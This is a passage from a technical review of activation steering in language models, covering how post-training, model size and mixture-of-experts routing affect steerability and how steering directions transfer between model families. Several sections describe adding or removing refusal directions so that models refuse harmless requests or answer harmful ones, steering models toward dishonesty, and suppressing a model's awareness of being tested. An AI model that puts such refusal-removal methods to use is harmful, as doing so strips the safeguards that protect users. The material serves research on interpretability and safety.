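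The hypothesis is also hard to reconcile with Clark's argument that steering can succeed where prompting fails because it acts before any output filter. If that is right, adding such filters should not lower the steering score. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on checkable answers made a post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B less varied in its attempts at maths problems. The model did better than its DPO predecessor when allowed 16 attempts per problem but worse when allowed 256. Similar training was associated with higher steerability on Clark's Think branch, which counts against a simple link between narrowing and resistance to steering, although less varied answers need not mean narrower representations.

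All of these scores are also very low. The same method scored 31.2 on Gemma 3 1B. Scores from repeated runs with different random seeds typically had a standard deviation of 5 to 7, and the largest gap between two post-trained OLMo checkpoints, 6.1, is within that range. The spread may be smaller for scores this close to zero, but Clark does not report it for OLMo. The default settings often failed on models above 4 billion parameters, and searching a wider range of settings sometimes helped a great deal (Gemma 3 12B reached 43.9), so an OLMo checkpoint with a low score may only have needed different settings. Because the results cover only one family, one method and one behaviour, I would treat the pattern as a reason to rerun the experiment with more seeds, not as a finding about safety training.

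### Floor and ceiling effects

Post-training also changes a model's unsteered behavior, which can make equal steering effects look unequal. Suppose a steering vector always changes the log-odds of refusal by 2, which multiplies or divides the odds by 7.4.

| Refusals without steering | Steered towards refusal | Steered away from refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.9% | 0.1% |
| 21% | 66% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 88% | 12% |
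| 98% | 99.7% | 87% |

Steering towards refusal adds 45 percentage points to the refusal rate of a model that starts at 21%, but less than 2 points for a model that starts at 98%, even though the vector shifts the log-odds of refusal by the same amount in both. The second model is at a ceiling because it already refuses almost every request. A model that starts at 1% is at a floor for steering away from refusal, because there are almost no refusals to remove. Comparing changes in log-odds avoids much of this problem, and so does comparing the steering strength at which each model reaches a 50% refusal rate, as Armstrong and colleagues did.

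Clark's score has a related weakness in that it counts an answer only if it crosses 50%, so an answer that moves from 5% to 28% adds nothing to it. On the final Think checkpoint, the average log-odds on honesty questions were 0.0 without steering, 0.6 with honest steering and −0.2 with dishonest steering. Shifts that small can switch an answer only if it started close to 50%. If DPO makes a model's answers more confident, fewer of them will switch even if steering moves the log-odds as far as before. The score gives extra weight to confident answers, but only to those that cross 50%. Average shifts in log-odds for every checkpoint would show whether DPO weakened the steering or only changed the probabilities the answers started from.

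### Function vectors improve with post-training

Experiments with function vectors gave a different result for DPO. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) built two kinds of function vector. They made demonstration vectors from prompts with worked examples, as in the original method, and instruction vectors from prompts with a written instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city". For both kinds, they used the 20 most useful attention heads and added the vector a third of the way through the model.

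The researchers tested demonstration vectors and instruction vectors on four checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. Demonstration vectors worked at every stage. Instruction vectors were weakest in the base model, improved after SFT and again after DPO, and changed little after the final reinforcement learning. For each model, the researchers left out tasks it could not do from instructions. This probably removed more of the hard tasks for the base model, so the gap between it and the later checkpoints may be larger than the results show.

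A low score for the base model could mean that it forms a poor vector or that it responds poorly to one. To distinguish these explanations, Davidson and colleagues added the post-trained model's instruction vectors to the base model. This raised the accuracy of the base versions of OLMo 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 7B close to that of their post-trained versions. These base models could evidently act on a good vector but could not form one from an instruction. The same test had little effect on the Llama 3.2 models or was slightly harmful.

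In base models, the attention heads that served only instructions were several layers deeper than those that served only demonstrations, but after post-training the two groups were at nearly the same depth. A steering layer chosen on a base model may therefore be the wrong one for its chat version.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found the same early jump with a probe for information given earlier in the prompt. In OLMo 2 7B, the probe's accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at SFT and then levelled off. The number of times the model failed to recall the information fell from 194 to 58 out of 400 at SFT, and then only to 48 by the final checkpoint.

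In a much broader comparison, Da Silva and colleagues found that post-training helped function vectors most where the base model had done poorly and when they built the vector from many heads, but task vectors got worse. One possible reason is that a task vector also erases whatever else a post-trained model stores at the position where the vector is inserted. The scores could also shift because post-training changed the five-example accuracy they are measured against, even if steering works as well as before.

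DPO helped instruction vectors in OLMo 2 but lowered honesty steering in OLMo 3. This disagreement could equally come from the difference between the methods, from noise in Clark's small scores, or from post-training itself, which might make a model easier to steer toward what it teaches and harder to steer the opposite way. The last explanation would fit because SFT and DPO mostly train models to follow instructions, while Clark's test requires the model to become less honest as well as more. But Clark looked for such resistance in 500 runs on several models and found that which direction was harder to steer depended mostly on the random seed. The same direction was harder across seeds for only 8% of questions.

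### Truthfulness survives post-training, and refusal changes

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers used the base model and two models trained separately from it, Meta's Instruct model and an SFT model from the Allen Institute. In each model, they computed a direction as the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements, then tested the base model's direction in the other two.

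As a probe, the base direction was nearly as accurate as the native one, or slightly more accurate, with differences between −2.3 and +3.8 percentage points on six datasets. It also steered about equally well. To measure steering, Du and colleagues took the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", which runs from −1 to 1, and computed the share of the available distance that steering covered. For false statements, this is

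effect = (after − before) / (1 − before)

Dividing the change by the remaining distance makes models with different starting points easier to compare. For example, a move from −0.9 to 0.8 gives 1.7 / 1.9, or 0.89. Native directions had effects of 0.62 to 0.91 in the two post-trained models, and the base direction's effects differed from these by at most 0.04. Results for Mistral 7B were similar. Because the models share their coordinates, these tests didn't need the fitted maps required for transfer between families.

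By contrast, the base model's refusal direction had a very low cosine similarity to those of the post-trained models. The table gives the share of 100 harmless requests that each Llama model refused after the researchers added a refusal direction.

| Direction added | Base | SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| The model's own | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| The SFT model's | not tested | 100% | 98% |
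| The base model's | 59% | 85% | 8% |

Du and colleagues conclude that the base model's direction transfers poorly to post-trained models. That is clearly true of Instruct, at 8%, but the direction had a strong effect on the SFT model, at 85%. This difference can't show that refusal drifts further from the base model with each stage of post-training, because Instruct was not trained from this SFT model. Two developers made them separately from the same base model, using different post-training.

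Harmless requests allow a fairer comparison because all three models refused almost none of them before steering. However, steering with the native directions reached the 100% ceiling, so these figures don't show whether the SFT or Instruct model is easier to steer. Before steering, the base model refused 21% of harmful requests and the post-trained models refused 98% to 99%, which leaves little room to reduce refusals in the base model or increase them in the post-trained models.

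The base model's low refusal rate could also distort the direction itself. A difference of means between harmful and harmless requests mixes harmfulness with refusal, and a model that rarely refuses contributes little of the second. Suppose that both models represent harmfulness as H and refusal as R, at right angles to each other, and that refusal contributes in proportion to how often the model refuses. The measured directions are then

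base: H + 0.21R

post-trained: H + 0.98R

The cosine similarity between these two sums never falls below 0.76, whatever the lengths of R and H. This kind of floor effect can therefore make the directions look somewhat different, but not nearly unrelated. Post-training probably did change something about refusal. Another part of the gap could come from the choice of layer and token position, which Du and colleagues made separately for each model.

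### Does refusal keep changing after SFT?

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) seem to report the opposite in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They trained several versions of a model from the same SFT checkpoint, using ordinary DPO and variants meant to make it safer, and found that nearly all of them preserved the refusal representation. They say this holds across four model families, but the four models belong to only two families in the sense used here: Llama (Llama 3.1 8B and Tülu 3 70B, which the Allen Institute built on Llama 3.1 70B) and OLMo (OLMo 3 7B and OLMo 3.1 32B).

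The researchers steered each trained version at a range of strengths, first with the refusal direction from the SFT checkpoint and then with a new direction from the version itself. If only the new direction worked, that would mean training had rotated refusal to a different direction. If neither worked, the model would have become harder to steer. For most versions, the old direction still worked, and its effects were fairly similar to those of the new one.

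These results are compatible with those of Du and colleagues, who compared a base model with post-trained ones, whereas Bhalla and colleagues started after SFT. Refusal may take its form during SFT and then largely keep it. DPO would help to preserve it, since its objective penalises departures from the starting model. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, found that in the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 1B, training on the first words of refusals changes activations in ways that partly match the model's refusal direction. This fits the idea that the direction forms when a model is taught to refuse.

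*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares the effects of ordinary SFT, SFT on written-out reasoning, and ORPO (a form of preference optimisation) on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. Each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those produced by the other two methods. In all three families, the directions from ordinary SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from SFT on reasoning. Two developers who start from similar base models could therefore end up with different refusal directions because they chose different training methods.

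A model's behaviour can change even when the direction stays stable. In Bhalla and colleagues' experiments, ordinary DPO lowered the average score on safety tests in all four models, for example from 0.874 to 0.830 in OLMo 3 7B, while the model complied with more harmless requests. The size of the drop in safety can also depend on earlier training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), DPO on human preferences reduced refusals by 9.1 percentage points in a model whose pretraining ended with web text, and by 6.8 points in one whose pretraining ended with safety data.

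Bhalla and colleagues trained their OLMo 3 7B on the preference data that OLMo 3's developers had released for the Instruct branch. If the released DPO checkpoint also became less safe, as theirs did, then safer behaviour is unlikely to have caused Clark's honesty score to fall from 1.8 to 0.6 at the DPO stage.

The variants that Bhalla and colleagues designed for safety are easier to compare directly, because they share a starting checkpoint and differ mainly in how they use the same preference data. One variant, reward shaping, adjusts the training objective according to how strongly each example answer expresses refusal. It gave the highest safety score in all four models, from 0.917 to 0.957, and the refusal direction worked much as before. Another variant shifts the model's activations away from refusal during training, so that the model has to learn stronger refusals to compensate.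 Only this variant made steering less effective. The effect occurred with both the old direction and the new one, when the researchers steered towards compliance. Its safety scores were lower than those of reward shaping in every model. How well a model's refusals could be steered therefore depended more on the training method than on how safe the model became.

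## Are larger models harder to steer?

There is no consistent evidence that steering gets harder as models grow. Some researchers found weaker effects in larger models and others found stronger ones. Much of the disagreement comes from how they chose the steering strength and what they counted as success. Larger models may be harder to steer into giving a wrong answer to a question they can answer well. Steering has worked in a model with 235 billion parameters, but it had almost no effect in one with 122 billion.

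### Refusal in three Llama 2 models

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, tested CAA on the Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each question asked for help with something harmful, such as stealing money, and offered a refusal and an agreement as answers. The researchers computed a refusal vector at every layer, added it at one layer at a time, and recorded the largest change in the model's answers. This peak effect fell with size, and they fitted the curve

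y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x)

where y is the peak effect and x is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives about 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B and 0.08 for the 70B.

Nearly all of the fall therefore occurs between 7B and 13B. The curve has three adjustable numbers and the researchers had three data points, so it could match almost any decline that levels off. For a 1B model, it predicts an effect of 1.66, which is impossible if y is a change in probability.

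Ali and colleagues suggest that steering has less effect on larger models because more computation follows the vector. A simpler possible explanation is the vector's strength. They set its length from the differences between refusing and complying examples, tried only that strength at each layer, and did not compare it with the length of the residual stream. The same procedure could therefore have turned the 70B model's stream less than the 7B model's. They left testing stronger vectors and adding a vector at several layers to future work.

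### Two OLMo 2 models

Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, also got better results from a smaller model. They steered OLMo 2 7B and 32B towards four faults: toxicity, hallucination, flattery, and claims that a source text does not support. They computed vectors in four ways and added them at every layer. Their overall score was the harmonic mean of steering success, coherence and variety of wording, which is low if any one of the three is low. The 7B model scored significantly higher in 8 of the 16 combinations of fault and method, and the 32B model in 2.

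Deshpande and colleagues used the same ten steering strengths for both models, apparently without scaling them to the residual stream. They also seem to compare the models across all ten strengths rather than at each model's best one. A model that responds well in only a small part of that range would score poorly, even if its best setting were excellent. They limit their conclusion to these two checkpoints.

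### The usable range of strength

A fairer comparison would measure each model's usable range, meaning the strengths that change the target behaviour enough while leaving other abilities mostly intact. A relative strength r is in the usable range if

B(r) − B(0) ≥ g and A(0) − A(r) ≤ ε

Here B is how often the behaviour occurs and A is accuracy on a test of other abilities. The researcher chooses the smallest useful gain g and the largest acceptable loss ε.

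In the following invented example, each cell gives the gain in the behaviour and then the loss in accuracy, both in percentage points. Suppose g is 50 points and ε is 3.

| Relative strength | Small model | Large model A | Large model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 5 / 0 |
| 0.2 | 55 / 1 | 10 / 0 | 10 / 1 |
| 0.4 | 80 / 2 | 30 / 1 | 25 / 5 |
| 0.6 | 90 / 8 | 60 / 2 | 45 / 20 |
| 0.8 | 90 / 20 | 75 / 9 | 60 / 45 |

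Steering works on the small model at strengths of 0.2 and 0.4, and on model A at 0.6. No strength works for model B, because its accuracy collapses before its behaviour changes enough. An experimenter who tested nothing above 0.4 would conclude that both large models resist steering. Llama 2 70B could resemble either large model, since Ali and colleagues tested only one strength and did not measure other abilities.

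Raj measured this trade-off in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show how size affects steering, but they do show how much the usable range depends on the allowed loss of ability. Raj steered seven behaviours in both directions, which gave 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. For each combination, Raj chose the strength that had the largest effect while keeping losses on three ability tests within a limit, then tested that setting on new questions. A setting passed if it still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit.

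| Largest loss allowed | Combinations with a usable strength | Passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 |

With the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour on new questions, so most failures came from the ability tests. Some of those failures may be statistical, because Raj required the lower end of the 95% interval to stay within the limit. If steering changed whether 3% of 1,500 answers were correct, with equal numbers in each direction, the interval would be about ±0.9 points, and a harmless vector could easily fail the 1-point limit.

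The range also depends on which abilities the researcher tests. Raj did not use GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, to choose the settings under the 3-point limit. With those settings, accuracy on GSM8K fell by an average of 10.2 points, though only 14 of the 56 individual drops were statistically clear because the test had 64 questions. The effect on behaviour may not carry over to free writing either. In written answers, steering moved flattery in the intended direction, but hallucination rose slightly whether Raj steered towards it or away from it.

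### False facts in Gemma 3

A 2026 forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, reports that the range of usable steering strengths shrank as models got larger. The author had Anthropic's model Claude run the experiment on Google's Gemma 3 models. Claude built a vector from the sentence "The caracara is a(n) owl", minus the same sentence with "hawk". It then asked each model what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon) while adding the vector at increasing strengths, and counted the answers that contained "owl". It also asked five simple Python questions to measure the damage to other abilities.

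Smaller models gave the false answer more easily. The larger ones became incoherent before they began to output "owl", like model B in the example. In tests of two more questions on the three smaller models, with vectors for Sydney against Canberra and Venus against Mercury, the usable range again shrank as model size increased.

The author chose false facts because some safety researchers use steering to stop a model from recognising that it is being tested, which also means making it believe something false. But the author thinks a clear, well-known fact may be harder to override than a vague impression of being in a test. The author also acknowledges that inexperience with steering may have caused the poor overall results, and is more worried by the difference between model sizes.

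Commenters objected that the experiment used the simplest kind of steering, and suggested better vectors, more layers and more varied questions. One commenter argued that larger models may have a more complex internal geometry, so adding a single vector could more easily produce activations that never occur naturally. The developer of AntiPaSTO, the honesty method that Clark tested on OLMo 3, reported no clear limit in Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. The author agreed that better methods deserve a more rigorous test, but replied that depending on a constant supply of new methods would be worse than having one that keeps working.

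The vector's quality is a concern because it came from a single pair of sentences. Bas and Novak found that vectors built from more examples could be used at higher strengths. The first vector also contrasted two wrong answers, so it did not directly push against "falcon". The coding test was coarse, since one extra mistake changed the score by 20 points.

#### Why a known fact may be hard to override

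The author's explanation is that larger models recall facts through more layers and with more redundancy. If a vector disrupts recall at one layer, later layers can still supply the right answer.

Larger models could also show this pattern without redundant recall, simply because they are more confident. This is the floor effect that also complicates comparisons of refusal. If a vector raises the log-odds of a wrong answer by 4, a small model that already gives that answer 10% of the time goes up to 86%, but a large model that gives it 0.1% of the time reaches only 5%. Measuring the log-odds at each steering strength would help distinguish the two explanations, because with redundant recall, the same relative strength should shift the log-odds less in a larger model.

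Larger Gemma 3 models were easier to steer on other behaviours. Blas and colleagues could steer personality in the larger models but hardly at all in the 1B model, and Nguyen and colleagues made the 12B model more open about hints while the 4B model barely changed. The larger models' resistance to the false facts was therefore not a general resistance to steering.

### Where larger models do as well or better

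Larger models may also be easier to steer because they represent more concepts well. Billa tested 23 two-answer concepts on five Pythia models trained on the same data. In the table, a concept counts as accessible if the logit lens gives the right token for more than 10% of its prompts at some layer. The last row shows the largest rise in the target answer's probability from steering, averaged over the concepts.

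| | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accessible concepts | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Mean rise in probability | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |

Billa calls the accessible concepts steerable, but the criterion doesn't involve steering. The steering effect was about 3.4 times larger in the largest model than in the smallest, but it had already reached that level at 410 million parameters, then dipped and recovered. The Pythia results therefore show that very small models steer poorly, with no clear trend above 410 million.

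Billa's experiments also pushed models towards wrong answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, steering raised the probability of "Europe" by 0.77 on prompts whose correct answer was "Asia", so a model of that size can be steered to complete a familiar fact wrongly. Unlike the owl vector, Billa's vectors were averages over dozens of prompts. Billa also tried every layer and measured only the next token. At a late layer, a vector can raise a word's score after the model has mostly finished recalling the fact, so the result doesn't show that the model would support the wrong answer in a longer reply.

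The task vectors that Da Silva and colleagues tested worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. A task vector is a copy of the model's own activation, so it already has a natural length and the researcher doesn't have to choose a steering strength. This removes one of the main problems in comparing models of different sizes. But a task vector specifies which task to do, such as naming capitals, and the model then uses what it knows without having to override that knowledge.

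A smaller benefit from steering also doesn't necessarily mean that a model is harder to steer. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, steered Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models towards the activations they produce for English questions, which improved the smaller models' answers to questions in other languages. The larger models worked more in the language of the question and were better at retrieving knowledge stored in different languages, so they probably had less to gain.

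### The same models can show opposite trends

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* shows how the settings can create a trend with model size. The researchers steered five Qwen3 base models towards concepts such as Paris. They measured how much the log-probability of words linked to Paris rose relative to that of words linked to a control concept, such as Tokyo.

The effect grew steadily with model size when the researchers used raw vectors at a fixed layer and a simpler measure based on the first token. But the raw vectors had between 12% and 27% of the residual stream's length, depending on the model, so some models were pushed harder than others. They then used relative strengths and counted the concepts that passed three tests: the concept's direction had to favour its own words, the control concept's direction had to do the reverse, and random directions had to do neither.

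| Share of concepts that passed | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed layer and strength | 50% | 88% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Layer and strength chosen for each model | 71% | 100% | 79% | 79% | 75% |

In the row with fixed settings, the effect appears to decline with model size, though that row covers fewer concepts. The fixed layer was two thirds of the way through the network, while every model did best at about four fifths. When the researchers chose the settings on some concepts and tested them on others, the effect rose by 0.31 each time the model doubled in size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73. A moderate increase is therefore still possible. They estimate that ruling out a rise of 0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

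For these results, the researchers measured the probabilities of words and did not test other abilities. They also allowed steering strengths up to four times the residual stream's length, enough to turn the stream by 76 degrees. Some of the successful settings could therefore lie outside the usable range.

Steering also had a significant effect in all five larger models, which have 24 to 72 billion parameters. The average effect fell from 11.0 in Llama 3.1 8B to 4.5 in Llama 3.1 70B, but rose from 21.0 in Gemma 2 9B to 22.9 in Gemma 2 27B. The researchers may have missed better settings for Llama 70B, because they tried only two layers and three strengths in the larger models, compared with three layers and five strengths in the smaller Qwen3 models.

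### Mixture-of-experts models and models above 70 billion parameters

Many of the largest open models use a mixture of experts (MoE). Each MoE layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 235 billion parameters but uses about 22 billion for each token.

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, the router selects experts based on the residual stream, so a steering vector can change which experts process a token as well as the input they receive. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RARE* that this makes ordinary steering less effective. Using a method that limits changes in routing, they raised average accuracy on TruthfulQA from 41.0% to 58.6% across six MoE models.

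Steering almost completely failed in one large MoE model, Qwen-3.5-122B-A10B. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) steered models along the direction of a probe that predicts which tasks a model prefers, to change which of two tasks the model chose. In Gemma 3 27B, switching from negative to positive steering changed the probability of choosing a task by 0.94. In Qwen the change was only 0.06, although its probe predicted preferences slightly better (a correlation of 0.946, against 0.874 in Gemma).

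Low strength doesn't explain this failure, because the change never exceeded 0.17 even when the researchers raised the relative strength from 0.05 to 2.0 at the layer where the probe worked best. They suggest that routing may be the cause, but the pilot used only ten pairs of tasks, and the models differ in family and size as well as architecture. Another possible cause is that the direction came from a probe, since probe weights often steer worse than a difference of means.

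Steering worked in an even larger MoE model. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) tried to make reasoning models spend less time checking their own work by finding a direction in Qwen3 1.7B, translating it into three larger Qwen3 models, and adding it at paragraph breaks in their reasoning. The two largest are MoE models.

| | 1.7B | 8B | 30B-A3B | 235B-A22B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative strength | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
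| Tokens saved, standard maths problems | 30% | 32% | 30% | 35% |
| Change in accuracy, standard problems | −2.1 points | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Change in accuracy, competition problems | −7.0 points | −3.2 | −5.4 | −5.6 |

The savings are similar partly because Vitenko chose each larger model's steering strength to match the small model's saving as closely as possible without losing much accuracy. The strengths are therefore more informative than the savings. The 235B model needed twice the relative strength of the 8B and 30B models, and at a strength of 2 it reached the token limit in 39% of its answers. Its usable range on standard problems therefore included 1.5 but probably ended before 2. A search that stopped at 1, which was enough for the three smaller models, could have made the largest one look resistant to steering. On competition problems, steering lowered every model's accuracy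 by at least 3 points, and the loss did not change steadily with size.

*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports smaller gains on a different kind of task. On three tests of reading and common sense, its method raised the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B by 1.2 to 4.4 points and that of a compressed Llama 3.3 70B, which is not an MoE model, by 0.6 to 1.8 points. The Llama model had little room to improve on one test, where it scored 98.6% without steering.

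So neither large size nor a mixture-of-experts (MoE) architecture is enough to prevent steering. To measure how much routing matters, a researcher could steer an MoE model twice with the same vector, once letting the routing change and once fixing it to what it would have been without steering. If steering had a much larger effect in the second run at the same relative strength, the change in routing would be responsible for the difference.

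## Do different models share the same internal directions?

Models from different families seem to share some internal directions, in the sense that researchers can translate a direction from one model into another and get a similar effect. The best results are for refusal and telling right answers from wrong ones, and they depend on fitting the translation on suitable texts. In a study of a different behaviour, random vectors worked about as well as translated ones. Successful transfer can't explain why steering fails in some models, because researchers have to leave those models out of the comparison.

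### How to carry a direction between models

Because each model has its own coordinates, researchers first fit a map between them:

1. Run the same unlabelled texts through both models and record each model's activation at the last token of every text.
2. Fit a linear map that predicts the target model's activations from the source model's.
3. Put a direction found in the source model through the map. The result is the carried direction.
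4. Use the carried direction in the target and compare its effect with that of the native direction, which comes from the target itself.

The usual method for step 2 is ridge regression, which chooses a matrix W and an offset b to minimise

Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − xᵢW − b‖² + λ‖W‖²

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the source's and target's activations on text i, and λ penalises large entries in W. For a difference of means δ, the offset cancels, so the carried direction is δW.

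Recovery is the effect of the carried direction as a share of the native direction's effect:

R = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_native − E₀)

E₀ is the result without any intervention. Suppose a model refuses 5% of harmless requests without intervention, 100% with its own refusal direction, and 56% with one carried over from another model. Recovery is then (56 − 5) / (100 − 5) = 51/95, or about 54%.

Two models can show high recovery and still arrange their activations differently. *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability* (Hoy, Lutterbach and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in models that process astronomical images. A fitted map roughly doubled how often the same objects were most alike in both sets of activations, but it did so by stretching some directions far more than others, so the models' original geometries were different.

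### Transfer between 110 pairs of models

Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) had already transferred refusal vectors between small models in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*. Armstrong and colleagues ran a much larger test on the eleven models whose refusal strengths they had measured. These models come from five families (Llama, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, Phi-3 and Mistral) and have 1 to 72 billion parameters. They used each model as the source for every other, which gives 110 ordered pairs.

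They transferred three kinds of direction between models. The refusal direction was the usual difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests. They added it to make a model refuse harmless requests, or removed it to make the model answer harmful ones. The correctness direction was the average difference between activations on right and wrong answers to 50 labelled questions. To answer a new multiple-choice question, they picked the option whose activations lay furthest along this direction. They compared the accuracy of this method with that of picking the option to which the model assigned the highest probability. The third direction was a sentiment probe built from 100 labelled reviews.

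The first map used 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains, including maths, law and code. Other maps also used unlabelled prompts relevant to the direction, such as 256 harmful and 256 harmless requests. The table gives average recovery, except in the last column, which gives the probe's accuracy (the native probes averaged 89.5%).

| Texts used to fit the map | Refusal added | Refusal removed | Correctness, ARC | Correctness, TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
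|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 71% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus relevant prompts | 102% | 82% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 78% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| School maths problems only | 2% | 4% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| No map, random direction | 1% | −1% | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

Negative values on ARC, a set of school science questions, mean that using the direction to choose answers gave fewer right answers than the model did without it. Choosing with a random direction amounts to guessing, which is much less accurate than taking the model's most probable answer.

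Control directions recovered at most 1% of added refusal, so the effect was specific to the refusal direction. These controls included random directions from the source that the researchers put through the map for ordinary questions. Just 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests were enough to recover 102% on average again, although the worst of 500 runs recovered only 44%.

When the map included relevant prompts, model family and size hardly mattered for refusal. Transferred directions recovered an average of 102% of the native effect, both within and between families. The direction from Llama 3.2 1B had 101% of the native effect in Llama 3.1 70B, and the reverse transfer had 96%. Size mattered for ARC. Directions from the two smallest source models recovered between −25% and 89% of the native effect, depending on the target model, while those from all the larger models recovered at least 86%.

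With ordinary questions alone, refusal recovery depended mostly on the target model, ranging from 12% in Qwen2.5 7B to 81% in Gemma 2 2B. The strength used for the comparison may explain part of this range. The researchers used the lowest tested strength at which the native direction made the target refuse at least half of the harmless requests. At that strength, Qwen2.5 7B refused 57% and Gemma 2 2B refused 100%, so a slightly worse direction would immediately lower refusals in Qwen but might make no difference in Gemma. Over the whole range of strengths, average recovery was 67% with ordinary questions and 95% with relevant prompts, so the 102% doesn't mean that carried directions are better than native ones.

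Removing refusal transferred less well at first because the researchers removed the same direction from every layer, and a direction from one layer may not fit the others. When they transferred a separate direction for each layer, recovery rose to 101% of what the target model's own per-layer directions achieved.

Phi-3-mini was an exception, more because of the method than because of transfer. Armstrong and colleagues scaled all activations to length 1 before fitting their maps. When they computed Phi-3-mini's native direction from scaled activations, the model still refused 81% of harmful requests, compared with 13% when they used unscaled ones. The direction carried over from another model closely matched the scaled native direction and failed in the same way.

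### Why the choice of texts matters

A map between two models can only carry over directions along which the source's activations vary in the training texts. If all the texts are maths problems, the activations hardly vary along the refusal direction, so the regression has almost no data for estimating the corresponding direction in the target. The penalty λ then shrinks that estimate towards zero.

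Armstrong and colleagues measure this with a coverage score. Split the source's activations on the map's texts into uncorrelated directions. Let sᵢ be the total squared variation along direction i, and let aᵢ be the part of δ that lies along it. Ridge regression keeps a share sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ) of each part, and the score is

c = √( Σ aᵢ² [sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ)]² / Σ aᵢ² )

Suppose λ = 1 and δ has two equal parts. The texts vary a lot along the first (s = 99) and very little along the second (s = 1/9). The map keeps 99% of the first part and 10% of the second, so c is 0.70. If adding texts raised the second s to 9, the map would keep 90% of the second part and c would increase to 0.95.

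They also prove a limit on how far the carried direction can be from the native one. Assume that the two models are linearly related on all the texts involved, so that y = xA + b plus random noise. The angle θ between the expected carried and native directions then satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²), where κ = ‖A‖‖δ‖ / ‖δA‖

The factor κ is at least 1, and it is large when the true relation A shrinks this direction much more than some others. The proof uses the fact that if the regression keeps a share p of one part of δ, it loses 1 − p, and p² + (1 − p)² is at most 1. The lost part of δ is therefore at most √(1 − c²) times as long as δ, and A can stretch it by a factor of at most ‖A‖.

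The average coverage of refusal was 0.88 with ordinary questions and 0.995 with relevant prompts. If κ were 1, the angle could be at most 28 degrees in the first case and 6 degrees in the second. If κ were 3, the limit in the second case would be 17 degrees, and the first case would have no limit because the right-hand side would exceed 1. The proposition assumes that the models are linearly related, so evidence for this must come from the experiments.

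Across more than 16,000 runs, those with higher coverage tended to have higher recovery. The rank correlation was 0.67 for refusal, 0.71 for correctness on ARC, 0.68 for correctness on TruthfulQA, and 0.45 for sentiment. Refusal runs recovered 99% on average when coverage was at least 0.95, and 4% when it was below 0.8. These thresholds don't apply to other directions. For correctness on TruthfulQA with ordinary questions, coverage averaged only 0.64, but recovery was 77%.

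Coverage mainly indicates whether a set of texts is suitable for carrying a direction. It does not indicate which models are easiest to translate between, since its correlation with refusal recovery across model pairs was −0.05 when every pair used ordinary questions. To choose a source model, the researchers replaced the target model's activations with ones mapped from each candidate source and measured how much the target's next-word predictions changed. Picking the source that caused the smallest change raised refusal recovery from 54% to 67%, compared with 80% for the best source in hindsight.

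Even texts from the same dataset can be too general to recover a direction well. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, but recovery on ARC was only 16%. The map's texts contained only questions, while the correctness direction compares activations on a question followed by an answer.

Coverage also explains an earlier negative result. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (Armstrong, 2026) reported that maps fitted on one domain failed on others, with an average R² of −3.83. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative R² is worse than always predicting the average activation. In the later study, single-domain maps scored 0.48 on their own domain and −1.94 on the other eight, while one map fitted on all nine domains scored 0.47. A map fitted on eight domains still scored −0.62 on the ninth, so fitting on a broad mixture of texts does not guarantee that a map will work on a new topic.

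### How similar are the activations overall?

Even the map fitted on all nine domains explained only about half of the variation in the target's activations. Some directions can therefore transfer well between models that otherwise differ a great deal.

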